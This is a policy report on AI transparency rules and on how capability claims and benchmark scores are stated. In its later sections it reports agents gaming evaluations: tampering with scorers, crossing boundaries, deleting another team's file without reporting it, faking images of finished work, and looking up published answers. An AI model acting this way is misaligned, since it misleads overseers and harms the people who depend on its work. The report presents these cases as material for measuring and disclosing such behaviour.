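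Other cases involve abilities that, according to the FTC, the product didn't have at all. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the "Active Listening" case, in which three companies claimed to target local ads using conversations that people's smart devices picked up with their consent. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the companies just resold data brokers' email lists at a large markup. Under the proposed orders, a media conglomerate would pay $880,000 and two smaller firms $25,000 each, and all three would have to stop misrepresenting such services. In another case, Air AI told small businesses that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service staff. The FTC alleged that its claims about performance and likely earnings were unsupported, and the proposed order includes an $18 million judgment and a ban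 on selling business opportunities. The companies in all these cases settled, so no court tested the allegations.

### The FTC's current policy

According to DiResta, the FTC has reduced enforcement against AI tools themselves but continues to act against deception about what they can do. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to review earlier orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025, the FTC cancelled an order against Rytr, a writing service that could generate customer reviews. It now held that a tool isn't unlawful just because someone could use it to deceive.

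In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy. Under the proposal, a wrong answer is not deceptive in itself, but a company may deceive its users if it misstates how likely wrong answers are, or if it secretly designs a system to put other aims ahead of the accuracy users expect. A disclosure can prevent this only if it is conspicuous enough to change users' expectations, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order that raised the question of how Section 5 applies when developers alter outputs to meet state law. Comments closed on 31 July 2026. The statement, if adopted, would not require companies to publish error rates.

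### The European equivalent

The EU's counterpart is the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. It prohibits false or deceptive statements about a product's main characteristics if they are likely to change an average consumer's decision. It also prohibits omitting material information that the consumer needs. Courts or authorities can require a trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. A company selling Workado's detector to European consumers would therefore face much the same demand for evidence. A separate 2006 directive protects businesses from misleading advertising, so it would be the more natural basis for a case like Air AI's.

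The rule on omissions could protect consumers a little more than the American cases do. If a company knows that its tax chatbot gets one answer in three wrong, a consumer body could argue that the error rate is material information and that withholding it is unlawful. The company would reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. The outcome would depend on what a court expects the average consumer to know, so the rule protects consumers much less reliably than a duty to state the error rate would.

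### Clinical software

American health care briefly had a disclosure rule that resembled Article 13. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that, from January 2025, certified health record software with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 "source attributes". These covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and plans for maintaining it. The information was for the software's users, so patients were in the same position as the loan applicant.

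Certification is voluntary, but the rule reached most of the health system. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software.

The federal health IT office, ONC, is about to remove the rule. It first proposed to cut 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven more. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the revisions included removing the source attributes, which the office called "AI model card" requirements. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), adopted in October 2026, cuts only 14 criteria but still removes the source attributes. It takes effect on 27 December 2026, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January.

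ONC says the changes will reduce burdens and support innovation. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports projected savings of $1.5 billion in compliance costs, but that figure covers the whole package and doesn't show how much it cost to comply with the source attribute requirements. Hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group may well get it, but a small clinic has less bargaining power and may not know what to ask for.

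## What do developers of general-purpose models have to publish, and what do they publish?

Downstream providers, and the banks they supply, depend on information from the model's developer. Under the AI Act, most of what model developers must disclose goes to regulators and business customers. California requires public reports on the most powerful models, and New York will from January 2027. These reports contain basic product facts and summaries of how the developer handles catastrophic risks.

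### Three readers under the AI Act

Article 53 gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation, which the AI Office and national authorities can request, and give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used to train the model. A model released under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties unless it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

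Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. As passed in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A voluntary code of practice from 2025 adds detail to the Act's requirements. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that companies that sign it promise to give downstream providers up-to-date documentation within 14 days of a request and to keep every version for ten years after the model goes on the market. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they haven't committed to the 14-day deadline.

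The table shows who receives what under the Act's original annexes and the code.

| Information | AI Office | Downstream providers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, release date, licence, types of input and output | On request | Yes | Optional |
| Architecture and number of parameters | On request | Yes | Optional |
| Type, origin and curation of training data | On request | Yes | Summary of training content |
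| Design choices and training method | On request | No | Optional |
| Computing power and energy used in training | On request | No | Optional |
| Safety framework (systemic risk only) | Unredacted, within five business days of its confirmation | No | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risks |

The training summary is the only document developers must publish in every case. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing more of their documentation but does not require publication.

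The middle column matters to the vendor that sells a loan chatbot to banks. If the vendor asks the developer about the model, it should learn the architecture, the licence and where the training data came from. But the annex listing the minimum information for downstream providers doesn't mention test results. The vendor could argue that it needs them to understand the model's limits, since Article 53 refers to capabilities and limitations in general terms. It would be wiser to run its own tests, because even the developer's full results are unlikely to cover questions about repaying a loan early.

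### California's public reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*SB 53*, 2025) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including operations used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

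Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its safety framework.

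The law limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. A chatbot that gives 10,000 borrowers bad advice falls outside this definition, and the required report would not show how often it does so.

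Large developers must also publish the framework itself, which describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use third parties and protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters learned in training). They must review it every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Violating its own framework is illegal for a company, which gives the framework some force but also gives the company a reason to keep its promises modest.

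Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published no report would break the law without risking this fine.

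A company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, because the duty begins when outsiders get access. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post documentation about the data they used to train it. It applies to far more companies than SB 53.

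### New York's version

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, it required an annual independent audit and a published, redacted audit report, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also prohibited the release of models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments signed on 27 March 2026 removed the audit requirements and the prohibition, and copied most of California's definitions and reporting duties. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

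The main differences that remain are these:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Large developers must file a statement and renew it at least every two years |
| Whistleblower protection specific to frontier AI | Yes | No |
| Regulator's power to add publication duties | No comparable power | Yes |
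| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services, will publish a list of the large developers that have registered. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a large developer that fails to file its statement can be fined $1,000 a day, a small sum for a company with revenue of $500 million. The department's power to add publication duties may matter more in the long run, since it could use that power to require information that neither state's statute does.

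New York opened its AI safety registration portal on 10 November 2026, and an Illinois law follows in 2027 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026).

Congress could override these state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would suspend state AI rules for three years. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would also override state laws. Neither appears to have been enacted. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT regards the California and New York laws as prime targets. Cooley notes that both laws stand until Congress or a court acts.

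### From model cards to system cards

A company can satisfy SB 53 by putting the required information in a model card or system card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, before any of these laws existed, as short documents to accompany trained models. A card would state the model's intended use and give test results separately for different groups and conditions. One of their example cards gave error rates by age and gender for a model that detects smiles in photographs. For a model with one job, a page or two can cover much of what a buyer needs to know.

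A general-purpose model has many uses, so a short list of error rates can't describe it. Developers of frontier models now often publish system cards, which also cover the safeguards around the model and devote much of their space to safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an outside assessment, scored what Anthropic had made public about Claude 4, the company's flagship in May 2025. It found that Anthropic had published risk evaluations with the release, named outside evaluators and reported how well its safeguards worked. Anthropic earned no points on the properties of its training data or the computing power used. The researchers searched all of the company's public material, so these were gaps in its system card as well.

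A borrower who read such a card could learn which dangers the developer had tested for and which uses it prohibits. The card would probably include benchmark scores too, though how to interpret them is a separate problem. But the borrower wouldn't learn how often the model gets loan questions wrong. The card also describes only the developer's model. The bank's chatbot adds the vendor's instructions and the bank's own documents, so its error rate may be quite different, and only the vendor or the bank can measure it.

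Developers sometimes publish material closer to ordinary users' concerns. Wan and colleagues mention an addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card on sensitive conversations, which covers effects on mental health after release. Their index had no indicator for these effects, so OpenAI got no credit for the addendum.

Many companies publish a model card or technical report, but Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally leave out essential facts about the model. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for model information, which includes size, components and architecture. A card can omit these facts and still comply with SB 53.

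### What thirteen companies disclosed

The index is the broadest available measure of what developers publish. The 2025 edition, which appears to be the latest, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies reported on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information with help from an AI agent. Two team members independently scored each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest the results.

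The mean score was 40.69, against 58 in 2024. The companies fell into three groups:

- IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, with IBM at 95, the highest score in the index's history.
- Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.
- Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

Differences of a few points within a group mean little because the reported scores are inconsistent. The paper gives Anthropic's score as both 43 and 46. It gives Meta's as 28, but a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, gives 31.

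The fall from 58 is much less certain than the low score itself. Only nine indicators stayed the same between the two editions. Another 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones, sometimes making them stricter. Participation also changed. In 2024 all 14 companies submitted reports, which made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. A company that stops taking part can lose points without withdrawing anything it has published. Mistral, which took part in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37 points.

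Developers did stop disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, which remained one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. They may be right, but comparing the nine unchanged indicators would test that better than comparing the two averages.

Developers disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The table shows the average scores alongside what the EU, California and New York rules require developers to publish.

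| Area | Average score | Required public information |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | 15% | Training summary (EU); data documentation (California) |
| Usage data | 25% | None |
| Computing power and environmental costs | 26% | None |
| Impact, including who uses the model | 29% | None |
| Risks | 32% | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments by large frontier developers (California, New York) |
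| Capabilities | 40% | Only what those risk summaries reveal about dangerous abilities |
| Acceptable use | 69% | Intended uses and general restrictions (California, New York) |

The laws therefore require public disclosure in the worst area, training data, but not in the next three. The AI Office can ask for figures on computing power and energy, but researchers who study AI's environmental impact have to rely on what companies choose to publish. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Meta was the only large American technology company to publish any, an estimate of 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions from training.

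Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. If the questions were in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability. Only four companies evaluated risks before release and reported the findings at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies are more reluctant to publish risk results because good capability scores help sell a model, while risk reports can invite lawsuits.

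IBM earned every available point for disclosing the resources behind its model, including data and computing power, and even published a cost estimate of $10 million, so a developer can disclose this much and still do business. But IBM's model was much smaller than those of the leading labs, and IBM sells mainly to other businesses. These customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their products, so they have reason to ask questions before they buy. The three highest scorers all focus on business customers. Developers that release a model's weights don't necessarily disclose much else. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all released weights and still scored in the bottom half.

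Companies that had signed the EU code, counting xAI's partial signature, scored an average of 11.2 points higher than the rest. This difference can't show that the code works, because the code appeared midway through the scoring process and the Commission couldn't yet impose fines. More transparent companies may also have been more ready to sign.

### Three gaps between disclosure and its purpose

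*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) argues that lawmakers who write disclosure rules for training data mistakenly assume that the required facts serve the stated goal, that companies will report them accurately, and that publication will change what developers do or what the public understands. The paper calls the resulting failures the specification gap, the enforcement gap and the impact gap. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the transparency index. The paper extends its criticism to the index, saying it isn't clear what effect each indicator is meant to have.

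The specification gap affects, for example, a photographer who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her pictures. Shen and colleagues distinguish descriptions of a dataset from access to it, which can mean the full data, a sample, or a yes-or-no query about whether a particular item is included. The photographer needs the query, but the EU's public summary and disclosures under California's AB 2013 provide descriptions. She might learn from them that the developer collected images from the web, which she probably suspected already. The developer would have good reasons not to open the whole dataset, including other people's privacy, but a query service would expose much less.

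SB 53 does better by this test if its goal is to warn the public about catastrophe, because the summaries it requires at least cover that subject. The legislature also wanted the public to know more about what frontier models can do. The required disclosures fall far short of that goal, since a list of languages and intended uses doesn't show how well a model performs.

Enforcement is harder because an outsider usually can't check a claim about training data by questioning the model. A model can learn from a text without ever reproducing it, and its outputs don't show whether the people in the data consented. Shen and colleagues expect that pressure to check these claims may have to come from people who know the facts, such as data workers and vendors. California's whistleblower rules protect only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents,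 so a contractor who labelled images would need protection from other laws. New York has removed its version of these protections, along with the audit requirement.

The EU has stronger formal powers. The AI Office can request the technical documentation, compare it with the public summary and, since August 2026, seek fines. However, both documents come from the same company, so the comparison could miss a falsehood that appears in both. The American states are still building their capacity. New York's oversight office had only just made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

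It is too early to measure the impact gap for these laws, but there are hints that disclosure rules influence what companies write. Wan and colleagues point out that Google's safety framework now mentions harmful manipulation, which the EU code lists as a systemic risk. This addition doesn't establish that Google changed its practice, for example by starting to test for manipulation because of the code. Incident reports may not show such changes either. California must publish annual reports on critical safety incidents from January 2027, but it will anonymise and combine the information, so readers won't be able to check a company's published risk assessments against the incidents it reported.

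## How can an ability or a limit be stated so that readers can rely on it?

Most large developers publish test scores, and EU law will require vendors of high-risk systems to give an accuracy figure. Even a true figure can mislead. In an invented example, a company sells clinics a tool that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The tool classified 460 of 500 photographs correctly in the company's test, so the brochure calls it "92% accurate". A nurse might take this to mean that 92% of the tool's alarms are right, and a patient might think that a clear result leaves an 8% chance of disease, but both would be far off.

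### What a usable statement contains

The brochure would need to say much more than "92% accurate".

| Element | For the eye tool | What a reader may wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether a photograph shows diabetic eye disease | The tool finds any eye disease |
| Test population | 500 adults with diabetes at two hospitals, 250 of them with the disease | It works equally well for children, or where few people are ill |
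| Metric | Agreement with a panel of three specialists: 92% for diseased eyes and 92% for healthy ones | 92% of alarms are right |
| Comparison | Nurses classified 88% of the same photographs correctly | The tool is no better than current practice, or far better |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 89.6% to 94.4% | It is certainly better than a rival that scored 91% |
| Version | 3.2 | The version now on sale performs the same |
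| Tools and effort | Majority verdict of five passes over each photograph | One quick pass is just as good |
| Known failures | Right on only 30 of 50 photographs blurred by cataracts | Errors are spread evenly |
| Date | Tested in March 2026 | The result is current |

The comparison matters because a program can be highly accurate and still useless. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the disease, a program that declared everyone healthy would be right 95% of the time, making it more accurate than the eye tool, but it would find no cases.

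An average accuracy is more useful when known failures are stated with it. Of the tool's 40 errors, 20 come from the 50 cataract photographs, and on the other photographs it is right about 96% of the time. A nurse who knows this can send patients with cataracts to a specialist and put more trust in the other results.

The entry for tools and effort matters because these can change a score more than the choice of model does. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) describes two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, recorded 62.7% with its standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another setup, a Provider Adapter. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with 99.9%. Both figures are genuine, but a buyer needs to know which setup is closer to the product being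 sold.

### What 460 correct answers establish

The 500 photographs are a sample, and another 500 would probably have produced a slightly different score. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the test. For a share p of n cases, a common approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.92 and n = 500, the margin is about 2.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 89.6% to 94.4%. If the tool had got 46 out of only 50 photographs right, the company could still print 92% in its brochure, but the interval would run from about 84.5% to 99.5%.

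An interval also helps readers avoid overinterpreting a small lead. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, a leaderboard of professional tasks for AI agents, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% (±4.7 points) and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% (±4.9 points), so the lead could easily be due to chance.

But the interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the hospitals have better cameras than the clinic, the tool's accuracy at the clinic could lie well outside the interval.

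The answer to the nurse's question, how many alarms are right, depends on how common the disease is. In the test, the tool caught 230 of the 250 diseased eyes (92% sensitivity) and cleared 230 of the 250 healthy ones (92% specificity). Suppose the clinic screens 1,000 people and 50 of them (5%) have the disease. At those rates, the tool catches 46 of the 50 and raises false alarms for 76 of the 950 healthy people (8%). Only 46 of the 122 alarms, or about 38%, are correct. A clear result is much more reliable, since 874 of 878 are correct.

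The tool is no worse than it was in the test, but the clinic has far fewer ill people to find. A rate of 38% may be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a second examination, but unacceptable if it leads straight to treatment.

The 38% is itself uncertain because sensitivity and specificity were each estimated from 250 photographs, which gives each an interval of roughly 88.6% to 95.4%. The share of correct alarms would be 29% if both were at the bottom of that range and 52% if both were at the top. A careful provider would state sensitivity and specificity separately and calculate the share of correct alarms for a few typical clinics.

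Readers can also underestimate how often a system will fail when it repeats a task. Suppose the company adds an agent that books follow-up appointments and succeeds in 92% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.92⁸, or about 51%. A clinic that makes eight bookings a day would then have at least one failure on about half of all days.

Failures may not be independent, though. The agent might always fail for the 8% of patients whose records contain two surnames and never fail for anyone else. It would still score 92%, but rerunning it for those patients would never help, and the clinic could safely rely on it for all the others. To distinguish this agent from one that fails at random, the company would have to run each task several times and report how many tasks succeeded every time.

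### When a tool says how sure it is

Many systems attach a confidence level to each answer. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches its results, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The eye tool's 500 answers might look like this:

| Stated confidence | Photographs | Correct answers if calibrated | Actual correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 400 | 396 | 380 |
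| 90% | 100 | 90 | 80 |

The actual results add up to 460, so the brochure's 92% is still correct. But the tool's stated confidence is too high, so a nurse who relies on "99% sure" will expect one error in 100 and get five.

Calibration alone isn't enough. A tool that gave every patient at the clinic a 5% chance of disease would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell any two patients apart. Calibration can also fail when a tool moves to a new setting. In the company's test, 230 of the 250 alarms were right, so labeling each alarm "92% chance of disease" would have been accurate. At the clinic, the accurate figure would be 38%.

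### One model, several messages

The choice of test can greatly change a reader's impression of a model. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the same model scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on paid freelance projects. Depending on which score they saw, readers might expect the model to handle almost any professional job or doubt that it could manage advanced mathematics.

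The two tests consist of very different tasks. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, condensing weeks of research into a question whose answer software can check. The freelance projects are whole commissions, with a client's brief and input files, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the index contains 240 projects, and the median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. An agent can fail a project by delivering one unusable file, even if it does most of the work well.

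The index also shows why a statement of an ability or limit should include who did the grading. When its makers tried AI judges in place of human reviewers, the AI judges overrated one AI model nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling project, an AI model submitted faked images of its work, and a reviewer could detect this only by opening the 3D file and checking its geometry.

A score can also depend on the model's budget. In the July 2026 round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50. It scored 16.1%, although it attempted only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. The makers reported that it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed the other 22, which is a good way to handle missing data. In the November results table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page, the newer model's score of 41.3% is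 labelled "High effort", while the other scores in that row have no label. A reader can't tell from the row alone how much of the difference is due to effort.

Combining many tests into an index doesn't settle whether a new model is better overall, because the result depends on which tests the index includes and how much each counts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave Astra 61 points on its Intelligence Index, the same as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led the field on Epoch's index with 166, while Sol scored 162.

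The most useful test for a buyer is usually the buyer's own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average on the grading criteria. That score doesn't mean the models could replace two-thirds of the staff, or even that two-thirds of their work was usable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which covers a later round, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its index.

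### How often agents cheat

Outsiders sometimes measure and publish limits that companies don't advertise. On 1 December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the check on a task without properly doing the task. Twenty models have a score for this benchmark, which is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

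*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and filed no report.

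| Models | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal describes the top result as cheating in 0.8% of scenarios, which can't be right, because one scenario out of 25 is already 4%. The figure is a percentage of runs, and a reader who confuses runs with scenarios will misjudge how widespread the cheating is. A rate of 4% could come from a model that cheats every time in one scenario and never in the other 24, or from one that cheats occasionally in all of them. A buyer could avoid that kind of task with the first model, but would have to monitor the second on every kind of task.

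The results show that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats more than GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks like these, but they are much weaker evidence for ranking models with similar rates. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and the best Gemini 4 model's rate of 8.0% is also uncertain, so the order of those two may be due to chance. All the models faced the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario could settle some close cases.

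The main source of uncertainty is the small number of scenarios, and more runs wouldn't remove it. Running one scenario 500 times instead of five would show very precisely how a model behaves there, but almost nothing about a situation that Gray Swan didn't include. Suppose a model never cheated in any of the 25 scenarios. Even if Gray Swan had drawn them at random from all the tasks a company might set, the model could still be prone to cheating in up to about 11% of those tasks. If the share were 11%, a random set of 25 would miss all such tasks about 5% of the time. But Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so the scenarios aren't a random sample of any company's tasks.

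A reported failure rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of cases. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a test where GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so in 48%. If there were no failures in 20 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, while no failures in 2,000 would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15%.

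Low rates also add up over many runs. If an agent's true rate of cheating were 0.8% per run, and runs were independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs would be about 55%. This assumes that the agent behaves the same way at work as in a test, and that the office's tasks encourage cheating about as much as the test's tasks do, though tasks vary a lot in this respect. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks.

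To recognise cheating, testers typically rely on human inspection or AI judges, but Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count of cheating cases more trustworthy, but only for the planted loopholes.

Gray Swan is separate from the companies it ranks, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers. It pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

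### Leaked answers and old scores

Testers call a test contaminated if the system had access to the answers, whether in its training data or during the test. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of runs on a security benchmark, but only 26.1% without cheating. The cheating included looking up published solutions. A milder problem is that developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark, which Hong and colleagues compare to coaching a student for the SAT.

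Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Epoch has gone further by using questions that nobody had answered. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a set of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. AI systems must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget, in a form that software can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two. Human mathematicians had solved none of the problems when Epoch chose them, so no model could have memorised the solutions. This also makes the score of 3% more impressive than it looks beside 97.6%.

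Tests can also contain errors. OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, and Epoch then had AI models flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to check. In June 2026, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 and removed seven. Because this changed nearly two-fifths of the tier, Tier 4 scores from before and after the update aren't strictly comparable, even for the same model. A capability statement should therefore give the versions of both the test and the system.

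A claim about an ability or limit needs a date because results change quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% in October 2025, 16.1% in July 2026 and 41.3% in November 2026. Anyone who still quotes the first figure as a limit of AI understates the best current result by a factor of more than 16. Specific weaknesses can also change when a model is updated. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so a buyer who relied on the older figure would distrust the newer model too much. A later update could just as well make a model worse.

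An update can change which cases a tool gets wrong without changing its score. Suppose version 3.3 of the eye tool corrects 20 old errors on photographs of patients with cataracts, but makes 20 new ones on photographs of very short-sighted people. It still gets 460 of 500 right, so the company can leave "92% accurate" in its brochure. A nurse who has learned to double-check patients with cataracts would now need to double-check very short-sighted patients instead.

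## Do notices and warnings help users judge AI correctly?

A warning that an eye-screening tool often fails on photographs blurred by cataracts helps patients only if the nurse notices it, understands it and can send those patients to a specialist. If clinics also start choosing other tools, the company has a reason to fix the fault. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, argue that disclosure policies depend on this kind of chain of responses. They analysed 18 policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who needed it. In the earlier *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies*, Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) considered it most important that the information become part of the everyday routines of the people who use it and the organisations that disclose it.

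A chatbot notice has the advantage that people can see it while they use the chatbot, but acting on it is harder. Someone who reads that a chatbot can make mistakes still doesn't know which answer is wrong, and may have no better source to turn to.

### The case against mandated disclosure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Schneider and Ben-Shahar, 2010) argues that compulsory disclosure neither informs people nor improves their decisions. It attributes this to the politics behind such rules, the incentives of the companies that carry them out and, above all, readers' limited ability to use the information. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) says that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." An AI notice could do harm if it leads legislators to believe they have dealt with a risk when they haven't.

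The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that this thesis overreaches and ignores many cases in which disclosure seems to work. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* adds that a disclosure should be judged by its aim. One with a static aim should help people choose among existing products, while one with a dynamic aim should push companies to change what they sell. A disclosure can have the dynamic effect even if few consumers read it, because journalists, comparison sites and competitors can read it instead.

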